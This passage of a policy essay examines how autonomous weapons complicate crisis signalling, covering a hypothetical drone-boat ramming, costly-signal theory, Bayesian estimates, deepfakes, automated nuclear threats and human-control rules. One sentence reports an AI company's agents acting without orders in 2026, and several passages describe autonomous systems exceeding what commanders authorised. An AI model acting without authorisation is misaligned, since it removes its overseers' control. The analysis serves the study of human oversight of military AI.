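The injured government also has to want a way out. If it does, Leys thinks the truth of the excuse may hardly matter. In another of his scenarios, an American drone and a Chinese air-defence system destroy each other along with their records, each side accuses the other, and war follows. Uncertainty can therefore help leaders who want to fight as well as those who already want to stop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Meserole, an AI policy specialist, who thinks a crisis would be exceedingly difficult to calm if a rival mistook a military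 AI accident for aggression. The paper concludes that states need ways to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons.

The public seems unlikely to blame the machine when an autonomous weapon fails. Leys cites a study in which people held civilian and military leaders just as responsible for failures such as lethal malfunctions when the weapon was autonomous as when it was not. He adds that leaders may retaliate even for an accident to protect their credibility.

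State A would also remain legally responsible for its boat if the software failed. Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that a state has a weak argument for denying responsibility when its autonomous weapon malfunctions and attacks civilians.

Minab raised a similar issue. Officials told Bloomberg that some American military staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. If State A blames its boat's software, the company behind it might likewise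 deny responsibility.

A government that had ordered the ramming could give the same excuse, but not indefinitely. Suppose genuine faults would cause an average of one such collision a year, each independent of the others. The Poisson formula, the standard one for such events, gives about an 8 per cent chance of three or more collisions in a year and a 0.4 per cent chance of five or more. State A could therefore lie once or twice without looking much less believable. In practice one software flaw can cause many collisions, so a cluster might result from carelessness instead of malice. State A would then have to explain why it kept sending out a boat it knew to be faulty.

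### Making the excuse believable

On 18 October 2026 a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologised the same day, said that Russian electronic warfare might have diverted the drone from a military target in Russia, and offered to share information with Lithuania. The two countries are on friendly terms and nobody was hurt, so Lithuania had little reason to doubt the explanation.

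State A would have to do more, because State B will suspect that State A wanted the launch out of the way. State A could send the boat's log to a neutral inspector, compensate the families, and keep every boat of that type in port until engineers had found the fault. Staying out of the disputed waters in the meantime would be the most persuasive step, because State A would give up whatever it might have gained from a deliberate ramming. Even an accurate explanation would look like a cover story if State A's other boats controlled the area the next morning.

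### When State B should speak

Within an hour State B can say with some confidence that one of State A's boats sank its launch. By saying so early, it can warn other vessels, start consulting allies and give its public an account before State A does. But its analysts put the chance of a deliberate ramming at only about 43 per cent. If State B's leaders call the sinking an attack, they will find it hard to accept later that it was an accident, an effect political scientists call "tying hands". State A may issue a denial before checking the boat and then feel obliged to defend that denial. If an intruder had seized the controls, State B would also have accused the wrong party of killing three people.

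After a day, State B may have the boat's log, State A's explanation and allies willing to sign a joint statement. If State A has refused a private request for the log, State B can include the refusal in its accusation. By then, State A may also have published its own version, and State B's opposition parties may be asking why their government has said nothing. The Dutch could wait almost six months, but the families and colleagues of the dead crew will soon speak publicly.

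State B could keep the secret permanently only if State A and every witness kept it too. That might be possible if the launch had been uncrewed, since the ramming happened at night and an ordinary satellite camera would have recorded little. But three people died, so a leak would make the government look as if it had hidden their deaths to avoid a quarrel. State A might also take the silence as permission to send more boats.

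In the first hour, State B could publicly name the boat and its owner, say that it does not know whether the ramming was deliberate, and privately ask State A for the boat's log by a fixed time. After seeing the evidence, its leaders could still accept that the ramming was an accident or accuse State A of an attack. But they cannot control the headlines, and many people who read that State A's boat has killed three coastguards will take it as an accusation of murder.

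## Signalling intentions during an incident

After the ramming, State A has to persuade the other government, which suspects it of killing three coastguards, that it meant no harm. Governments try to do this by signalling, which means speaking or acting to change what a rival believes about their intentions. This is hard for State A because a guilty government would say much the same things as an innocent one.

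In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why words alone persuade so little. He asks why states fight when a settlement would spare them both the losses of war. Part of his answer is that each state knows things its rival doesn't, such as how far it will go, and has good reasons to misrepresent them. In his model, one state makes an announcement without risk or sacrifice, and its rival then decides how much to demand. If some announcement led the rival to demand less, every state would make it, whether or not it was willing to fight, so the rival would learn nothing from it. In the same way, if State B were more lenient toward governments that claimed an accident, every government would claim one.

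Fearon's main example is the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A few days later the German chancellor worried that Britain and France might back Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing. He avoided asking London directly what it would do because he was hiding how firmly Germany supported Austria. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

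Words alone can sometimes be credible. Fearon accepts that states which deal with each other often can build a reputation for honesty. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) describes research on how private talks can change beliefs even when they have no direct downside for the speaker, for instance because a state wants its rival to believe it next time. Two coastguards that talk every week could benefit from this more than two governments that speak only in emergencies.

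### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an act or statement whose consequences would deter a state with other intentions from imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides these signals into two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that would hurt them to break, usually because voters would punish them for backing down. They sink costs by using resources at the start that they cannot recover, for example to mobilise troops.

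In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands (making a promise that is hard to back out of) or by sinking costs (spending money up front). They do better on average by tying their hands, because a promise has no consequences for them unless somebody tests it, but this carries a greater risk of war. Bluffing is possible in the model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005), where mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and also makes victory more likely if war comes.

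These theories mostly concern a state that wants to show it will fight. State A wants to show that it did not intend to fight, but the same test applies. Its president could tie her hands by promising on television to hand over the boat's log by noon and accept a neutral inspector's finding. If someone had ordered the ramming, she would have to either break the promise or reveal the order. Keeping every boat of that type in port would sink costs, because State A could not get back the lost weeks of patrols. However, voters who would punish the president for breaking her promise may also punish her for making concessions to a rival.

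State B can also tie its hands by announcing that it will sink the next uncrewed boat that comes within 500 metres of a launch. A human captain who heard the warning could turn away, but a boat with faulty steering software might keep coming, and State B's leaders would then have to fire or look weak.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs are incurred later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the sender can offset them by doing what it said it would do. In four experiments, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each was told that the signal cost X nothing, a little (2 out of 10) or a great deal (10 out of 10), and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

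| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs, low-cost signals persuaded people no better than signals with no cost. High sunk costs and firmly tied hands made signals more credible, but the effect of high instalment costs was too small to distinguish from chance. Each increase in reducible costs raised credibility.

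If governments react as the experiments' participants did, a token payment to the families would help State A no more than a free apology. State A could instead place a large deposit with a neutral bank, refundable only if it delivers an intact log, which would be a reducible cost. The experiments are weak evidence of how governments would react, because the participants judged a threat between two imaginary countries and had nothing at stake.

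### What a denial and a set of records are worth

State B's analysts put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 43 per cent after the radar track showed the boat turning towards the launch. Suppose that State A now denies it and offers nothing else. The analysts think an innocent government would issue such a denial 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.43 × 0.8) ÷ (0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.9) = 0.344 ÷ 0.857 ≈ 0.40

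Now suppose that State A hands over records that a guilty government could seldom produce, such as a tamper-evident log together with the instructions given to the boat's supervisors. The analysts expect these from 20 per cent of guilty governments and 80 per cent of innocent ones, since some innocent governments would rather protect their secrets:

(0.43 × 0.2) ÷ (0.43 × 0.2 + 0.57 × 0.8) = 0.086 ÷ 0.542 ≈ 0.16

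After a bare denial, State B still puts the probability of a real attack just above 37.5 per cent, the threshold for retaliation if its leaders care more about leaving a real attack unanswered than about retaliating by mistake. With the records, its estimate falls far below that threshold.

On the same figures, 80 per cent of guilty governments would refuse State B's request for the records, compared with only 20 per cent of innocent ones.

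| Suspicion after the radar track | After a bare denial | After the records | After a refusal to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23% | 8% | 57% |
| 43% | 40% | 16% | 75% |
| 67% | 64% | 33% | 89% |

If an innocent State A withheld its log to hide how poorly its sensors work at night, State B's suspicion would therefore rise well past the threshold, even if State B had started out fairly trusting. Fearon describes a similar dilemma that Japan faced in 1904, when it knew that its army was stronger than Russia believed. Showing Russia why might have avoided a war, but it would also have revealed how Japan planned to win.

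If suspicion of State A is at 43 per cent, any action that guilty governments take less than four-fifths as often as innocent ones would bring it below 37.5 per cent. At 67 per cent, State A would need a much stronger signal, one that guilty governments send less than three-tenths as often. All these percentages are guesses about how other governments behave, and analysts who distrust State A will assume that it can forge almost anything.

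### Signals sent through machines

Governments often misread each other's movements even when people order them. The U.S. Department of Defense (2014) has released an account of a simulated crisis in which China moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to keep them safe. The United States took this as a deliberate show of resolve and sent its own missile submarines to sea. China then moved submarines into the Bohai Sea, intending the United States to notice, but American intelligence missed the movement.

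Software will cause more military movements that nobody intended as signals. After the ramming, State A's fleet program might send two more boats into the area to fill the gap in its patrol pattern. State B would see reinforcements arriving within an hour of the deaths. State A's admirals might not know that the boats had moved, let alone that they needed to explain the move.

Restraint by a machine is also easy to overlook. Suppose that State B's other launch fires warning shots and State A's boat, following its programming, does not fire back. State B's crew cannot tell whether the boat held its fire, failed to notice the shots or had no ammunition. The other side can credit a human captain for holding fire under provocation, but State A would have to explain that its boat was programmed not to shoot, and State B would have no other evidence of this.

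Sending a machine is also an ambiguous signal. A study group at the Belfer Center argues that autonomous weapons make threats more credible without a large mobilisation because they can project power cheaply. By Fearon's logic, the low cost should weaken the signal, since a government that cared little about the waters could also afford to send a few drone boats. Quek's concept of reducible costs offers a way to reconcile the two views. A fleet of drone boats may be weak evidence of how much State A cares, but it lowers the cost of fighting, which makes State A's threat to fight easier to believe. State B might reasonably conclude that State A would fight with its machines but stop when its sailors were in danger.

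### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the best-known wargame on these questions. The game was set in a future Asia where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a dominant China, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

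In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. The fighting spread until people died, although the team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Wong says "it was a different game after that". This fits the evidence that governments respond more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew. It also suggests that the invented case begins at the more dangerous stage, because the ramming has already killed three people.

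Players also signalled resolve and commitment by switching their systems to different autonomous settings. This may work in a game, where players can find out what the others have done. At sea, the boat would look the same to State B whichever setting State A had chosen, so State A would have to announce the change and hope that State B believed it.

From the game, the report concludes that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if allies judge a commitment by the whole force and an attacker thinks mainly about whom it would have to kill. The question is pressing for the United States because its allies in Asia have long treated the presence of American troops as a promise to defend them.

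The team also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A motorboat that slows down, switches on all its lights and turns its stern towards an approaching boat is plainly trying to avoid trouble, but software trained to predict courses and speeds may register only that it has slowed.

Wong and her colleagues call their work exploratory. A single game cannot show whether the same players would have escalated as far with crewed ships. The game is better evidence that these problems can arise than of how often they would.

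### A threat that nobody can call off

If a government can show resolve by handing control to a machine, automating nuclear retaliation is the most extreme way to do it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the argument, starting from Schelling's problem that a threat of mutual destruction is hard to believe. Leaders can make the threat more believable by issuing it in public, putting forces on high alert or letting junior officers launch, but a person must still decide to fire. Fear of the consequences would not stop a computer unless somebody programmed it to take them into account. A leader who switches on an automatic system is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can avoid a crash.

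The Soviet Union built something close to this. Once switched on, its Dead Hand system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, so a human still made the final decision. The system's purpose was to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether a state could also use full automation for aggression.

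The experiment used a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. All respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon. The explicit threat had two versions, one in which Putin would decide whether to launch and one in which an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one of these versions, and members of the British parliament (MPs) read both. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

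| Question | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a launch more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Were people less willing to cross it? | Yes | Slightly, but possibly by chance | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Was an accidental launch more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

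The second public survey was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the decision-maker, or that they thought a machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

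Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automation. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought a launch likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the public more supportive of higher defence spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

False alarms are the main objection to automation. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. A fully automatic system would have had no person to make that judgement. Hackers might also trigger such a system.

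False alarms also weaken the threat. Coercion works only if the rival expects to be safer by complying. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more if NATO stayed behind the line. By the respondents' own estimates, then, automation did not increase the safety NATO would gain by obeying Russia. Those who became readier to back down may have been reacting to a more frightening situation, which is a weak basis for predicting what a government would do.

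In the story used in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), intelligence agencies confirmed that the automated system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would find this very hard to prove, because it would not show its source code to an enemy, and because governments have a reason to claim automation falsely if it helps to win concessions. They argue that a rival may still give way without being certain, and that a public announcement puts a leader's reputation at stake. They also describe the effects they found as modest and advise NATO countries never to build such a system.

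State A could try a conventional version by announcing that its boats will automatically ram any vessel that enters the disputed waters. State B's crews might then stay away. But one of the boats might also ram a fishing vessel that had drifted in with a dead engine, and State A could no longer blame a collision on a malfunction, because it had announced that the boats would do this.

### Forged messages

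AI also makes it easy for outsiders to send signals in a government's name. On 10 May 2025, in the hours after India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase, synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025). Nazir and Imtiaz also describe the recording in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, but do not name the commander or say how many people heard it.

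A genuine nuclear alert is a costly signal because it usually involves moving weapons and raises the risk of an accident. The forger copied only the announcement, which involves no such movement or risk. Indian officials could in principle have checked whether Pakistani launchers were moving, but the simulated crisis with China suggests they might have misread any movement they found.

A forged video from the day before is better documented. It appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft, and NDTV and several other large Indian news outlets reported it as fact. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) traced the footage to a press conference from the previous year, to which someone had added new audio. The Indian fact-checker Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*,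 noticed that the lip movements did not match the voice. Nighat Dad, founder of a Pakistani digital rights group, thought the match was nearly perfect. She told the broadcaster ABC, in a report carried by RNZ (2025), that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words showed the video was fake.

Other forgeries imitated political leaders. BASIC, a British security think tank, describes videos in which Prime Minister Modi and his foreign minister seemed to apologise to Pakistan. After the ceasefire, somebody altered a 2020 clip of President Trump so that he appeared to accuse India of breaking it with a drone attack on civilians. The altered clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025). The fake message appeared to come from an outside power whose officials had pressed both sides to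 stop fighting.

The Tribune (2026) reports that SIPRI researchers think AI-generated disinformation could have "easily spiralled" the crisis into a longer confrontation, possibly a nuclear one. There is no clear evidence that either government acted on a forgery. CISS, a Pakistani research institute, argues that there was still time to verify claims in 2025 because people made and spread much of the false content. Generating realistic audio and video now takes minutes.

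Forgeries also make genuine recordings less useful as evidence. Suppose State B thinks there is a 43 per cent chance that the ramming was deliberate when audio of State A's admiral ordering it appears online. If the ramming was deliberate, a real recording had a 5 per cent chance of leaking. If forgers produce a fake after only 1 per cent of such incidents, deliberate or not, the audio should raise State B's estimate to about 82 per cent. If they do so after 20 per cent of incidents, the estimate should rise only to about 47 per cent. Frequent forgeries would therefore help a guilty admiral, because he could more easily dismiss a real recording as fake.

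### Proving who sent a message

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposes a pledge against simulated communications on both political and military channels between the United States and China, along with agreed ways to verify messages.

Checking that a message is authentic is fairly simple. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the wording of the message. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, and changing a single word makes the check fail. For telephone calls, the receiver can hang up and ring back on a number agreed beforehand, or ask a question that only the real official could answer. Governments have to set up both methods before an incident, because they cannot safely exchange keys or phone numbers over a channel they already suspect.

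The promise not to forge messages on the channel between the two governments is harder to rely on, because breaking it would be easy and hard to trace, and it would not bind a third country or a private forger. The forgeries described from May 2025 all circulated in public, on channels that neither government controlled. The promise would still be useful, since a forged presidential message is most dangerous on a channel that leaders trust. A government caught forging one would also lose the use of the channel.

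Kahl also suggests that both countries require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime. This would make signals easier to interpret. If State B knew that State A's boats could not fire without a person's order, it could treat a shot as deliberate and a strange manoeuvre as a possible fault. State B would still need a way to verify that State A was following the rule.

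If the admiral's forged voice had spread across State B by morning, State A could send a signed message within minutes disowning it. State B would then know that the denial came from State A's government, but not whether it was true, so it would still want the log.

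## Controlling which people and machines may act

Armed forces decide in advance who may use force and on what conditions. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver described the central difficulty of doing this. Leaders want weapons that always work when they order an attack and never work otherwise. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one goal usually weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with the capital.

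American presidents have both handed authority over nuclear weapons down to commanders and kept it at the top. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Feaver calls Eisenhower's approach delegative control and Kennedy's assertive control. Officers can also undo a safeguard that leaders have ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they could never delay a launch, which the Air Force denied.

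Adding approvers does not remove the trade-off between allowing improper requests to fire and blocking proper ones. Suppose each approver passes 10 per cent of improper requests and blocks 5 per cent of proper ones, for instance by not answering in time. If k approvers must all agree and they err independently, an improper request succeeds with probability 0.1ᵏ and a proper one fails with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ. If any one of the k can approve, those probabilities are 1 − 0.9ᵏ and 0.05ᵏ.

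| Rule | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves | 10% | 5% |
| Two people must both agree | 1% | 9.8% |
| Three people must all agree | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Either of two people can approve | 19% | 0.25% |

The figures overstate the benefit of the stricter rules, because people who look at the same screen tend to make the same mistake. If a faulty display accounts for 8 percentage points of a 10 per cent risk of a wrongful attack, a second approver cuts that risk only to about 8 per cent. AI can cause such shared errors when everyone relies on the same program for their picture of the situation.

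### Machines, contractors and companies

Feaver wrote about officers, who might disobey. An autonomous weapon can break the "never" rule without disobeying, by applying its commander's authorisation to a situation the commander did not imagine. State A's admirals may have authorised their boat to hold its position against intruders without thinking of a crewed launch that refused to turn away. The "always" rule fails if the boat has to wait for an order while its radio is jammed.

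Automatic cyber defences face the same problem at higher speed. They isolate infected machines or block traffic before anyone has read the alert, and a more aggressive system might strike back at the server the attack came from. If the attacker had hijacked that server, the counterattack could hit a hospital in a third country. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

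Contractors answer to their own managers as well as to military officers. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to the waters off Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later wrote that he had not wanted the company to be complicit in a major act of war. For Ukraine this was a failure of the "always" requirement, that a system work whenever authorized commanders order its use. Musk, a private citizen, had also exercised a veto over escalation that no government had given him.

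An AI company has even more influence, because it can change a model after a navy has tested it, restrict what the model will do, or withdraw it. Its AI agents can also act without orders, as OpenAI's did in 2026. A government that wants to control its own forces therefore also needs control over software updates, including the right to refuse one during a crisis.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when they may use force. American rules allow commanders to defend themselves against a hostile act or "hostile intent", the threat of imminent attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew never fired, and the Navy afterwards pressed its captains to use their right of self-defence. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

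Both crews had to judge intent, and that judgment is even harder to write into software. A programmer must turn "hostile intent" into measurements, such as a vessel closing at more than 30 knots within 500 metres. That test would flag a smuggler fleeing the police and miss an attacker who approached slowly.

One state's rules can also conflict with a rival's. If State B has told its crews to hold course against any uncrewed vessel, and State A's software treats a vessel that holds its course as a threat, State A's vessel could ram State B's even though both rules are sensible on their own. The governments could prevent this by sharing their rules, but each would then know exactly how far it could push the other.

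### Approval for each use

American policy does not require a person to approve each use of force, though that seems the most direct safeguard. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander may supply by deciding where and when to deploy a weapon.

Even where a navy requires approval, automation bias can make it meaningless. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from an analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make an officer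 more likely to trust AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public at a screen, and a professional under fire might do better or worse.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, expects the bias to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) adds that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. The false report about the Chinese ship shows why disclosure matters, since it looked like any other intelligence report and officers further up had no obvious reason to give it special scrutiny.

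Approval can also become a formality when people must make many decisions. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine every target independently.

An armed force can test whether the officers who approve targets are paying attention by planting false ones. Airport security staff already face a similar test, in which software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. Suppose an attentive officer would reject 80 per cent of planted targets and an inattentive one 5 per cent. Ten planted targets would be enough to tell them apart, because the attentive officer would have less than a 1 per cent chance of rejecting fewer than five, and the inattentive one would almost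 never reject five or more. However, officers who expect planted targets may hesitate over a real one.

### Limits on area and time, recall, and separate warning systems

For more than a century, governments have limited how long automatic weapons may stay active. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. The same reasoning applies to an autonomous boat, because what its commander knew when it left port becomes less reliable with every hour. If a fishing boat wanders into an empty patrol area once every fifty hours on average, the patrol boat has about an 8 per cent chance of meeting at least one on a four-hour patrol and a 76 per cent chance on a three-day patrol.

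Limits on where a machine may operate fail when it cannot determine its position correctly. An enemy who feeds a boat false satellite positions can lead it out of its permitted area without its software registering a violation. Electronic warfare may have sent a Ukrainian drone into Lithuania in October 2026 in much the same way.

The ability to recall forces lets commanders change their minds. During the Cold War, American bombers that took off on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio could not start a war. Commanders could not recall missiles after launch. An autonomous boat also needs a default action for when it loses its link, and a rival who learns the default can exploit it. If the boat stops, the rival can jam its link and tow it away, but if it carries on, nobody can call it back. An intruder who steals the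 shut-off command can also disable the whole fleet.

When early warning is separate from response, the system that detects an attack cannot launch the reply. The United States also seeks confirmation of a missile attack from two independent kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and radars track the missile. This check loses much of its value if one AI program interprets both sets of data, because a single flaw could produce two matching false alarms. Shanahan fears that errors could spread this way through connected systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary networks feed into them.

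### The case against strict approval

Strict approval rules can lose battles. The *Stark* carried an automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. The gun might not have saved the ship, since the superstructure probably blocked its line of fire, but no crew has time to approve each burst against a missile seconds away. Approving a drone's strike also requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam or trace. Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia have therefore added software that steers the drone over the last stretch to the target after jamming cuts the link. A force that forbids such software makes its drones easier to stop by jamming.

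People also introduce errors. Equipment on the *Vincennes* correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Suppose that software identifies 97 per cent of contacts correctly and an officer 90 per cent. If the officer judges every contact alone and overrules the software whenever they disagree, the pair is right 90 per cent of the time, no better than the officer without the software. If he always defers to the software, his review only adds delay. He improves the result only if he can recognise the cases that the software gets wrong.

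An officer may well have relevant information that the software lacks. A coastguard officer might know, for example, that a festival fills the bay with small boats tonight, or that the neighbouring state's president is visiting. Such knowledge matters a great deal in a peacetime encounter but very little when a missile is five seconds from impact. The case against strict human approval is therefore strong for missile defence and open warfare, but weak for patrols in disputed waters, where an officer usually has a minute to think and a wrongful attack could start a war.

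Governments still fear falling behind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. On 30 September 2026, days after the Washington summit, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports the announcement along with two bills by Senator Mark Kelly, which are meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Congress has not passed them.

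### What Biden, Trump and Xi have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House readout, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is not binding and covers only that decision, which Shanahan points out comes at the end of a long process. American doctrine divides nuclear command into managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. A state could automate all of these except deciding and still comply with a narrow reading of the commitment.

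France, Britain and the United States made a broader commitment in a 2022 United Nations paper, promising to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That would include early warning, though the paper did not mention AI. Shanahan notes that the first draft of an American declaration on military AI used the same wording, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

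The September 2026 summit produced no written promise about human control. The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces the incident channel and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two items. Xi did say in his remarks at the White House that the two countries should ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

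Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent described an agreement on military AI to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three different ways. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's call and does not mention weapons or military decisions.

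| Date | Who spoke or published | Wording | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | White House readout | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear use only |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi, at the White House | "the development of AI is always under human control" | All AI, no detail |
| 19 November 2026 | Xinhua, on Xi's remarks | AI "always remains under human control" | All AI, no detail |
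| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, on CNBC | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, on CNBC | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, on CNBC | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation |

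Bessent's formulas would have very different effects on State A's patrol boat. If a human must take part in every military decision, the boat is not allowed to steer itself. If the rule covers only major actions, the result depends on whether ramming a launch is major, and nobody would have called it that before three people died. Under the last formula, State A has done nothing wrong, since a person sent the boat out. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", so an officer who only received a notification might count as involved.

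VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, and told NBC in an interview that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two armed forces have meanwhile been negotiating a separate memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes its progress as slow, amid differing views within the American administration. Trump and Xi can return to the subject in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

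### Red lines for cyberattacks and a pledge for encounters

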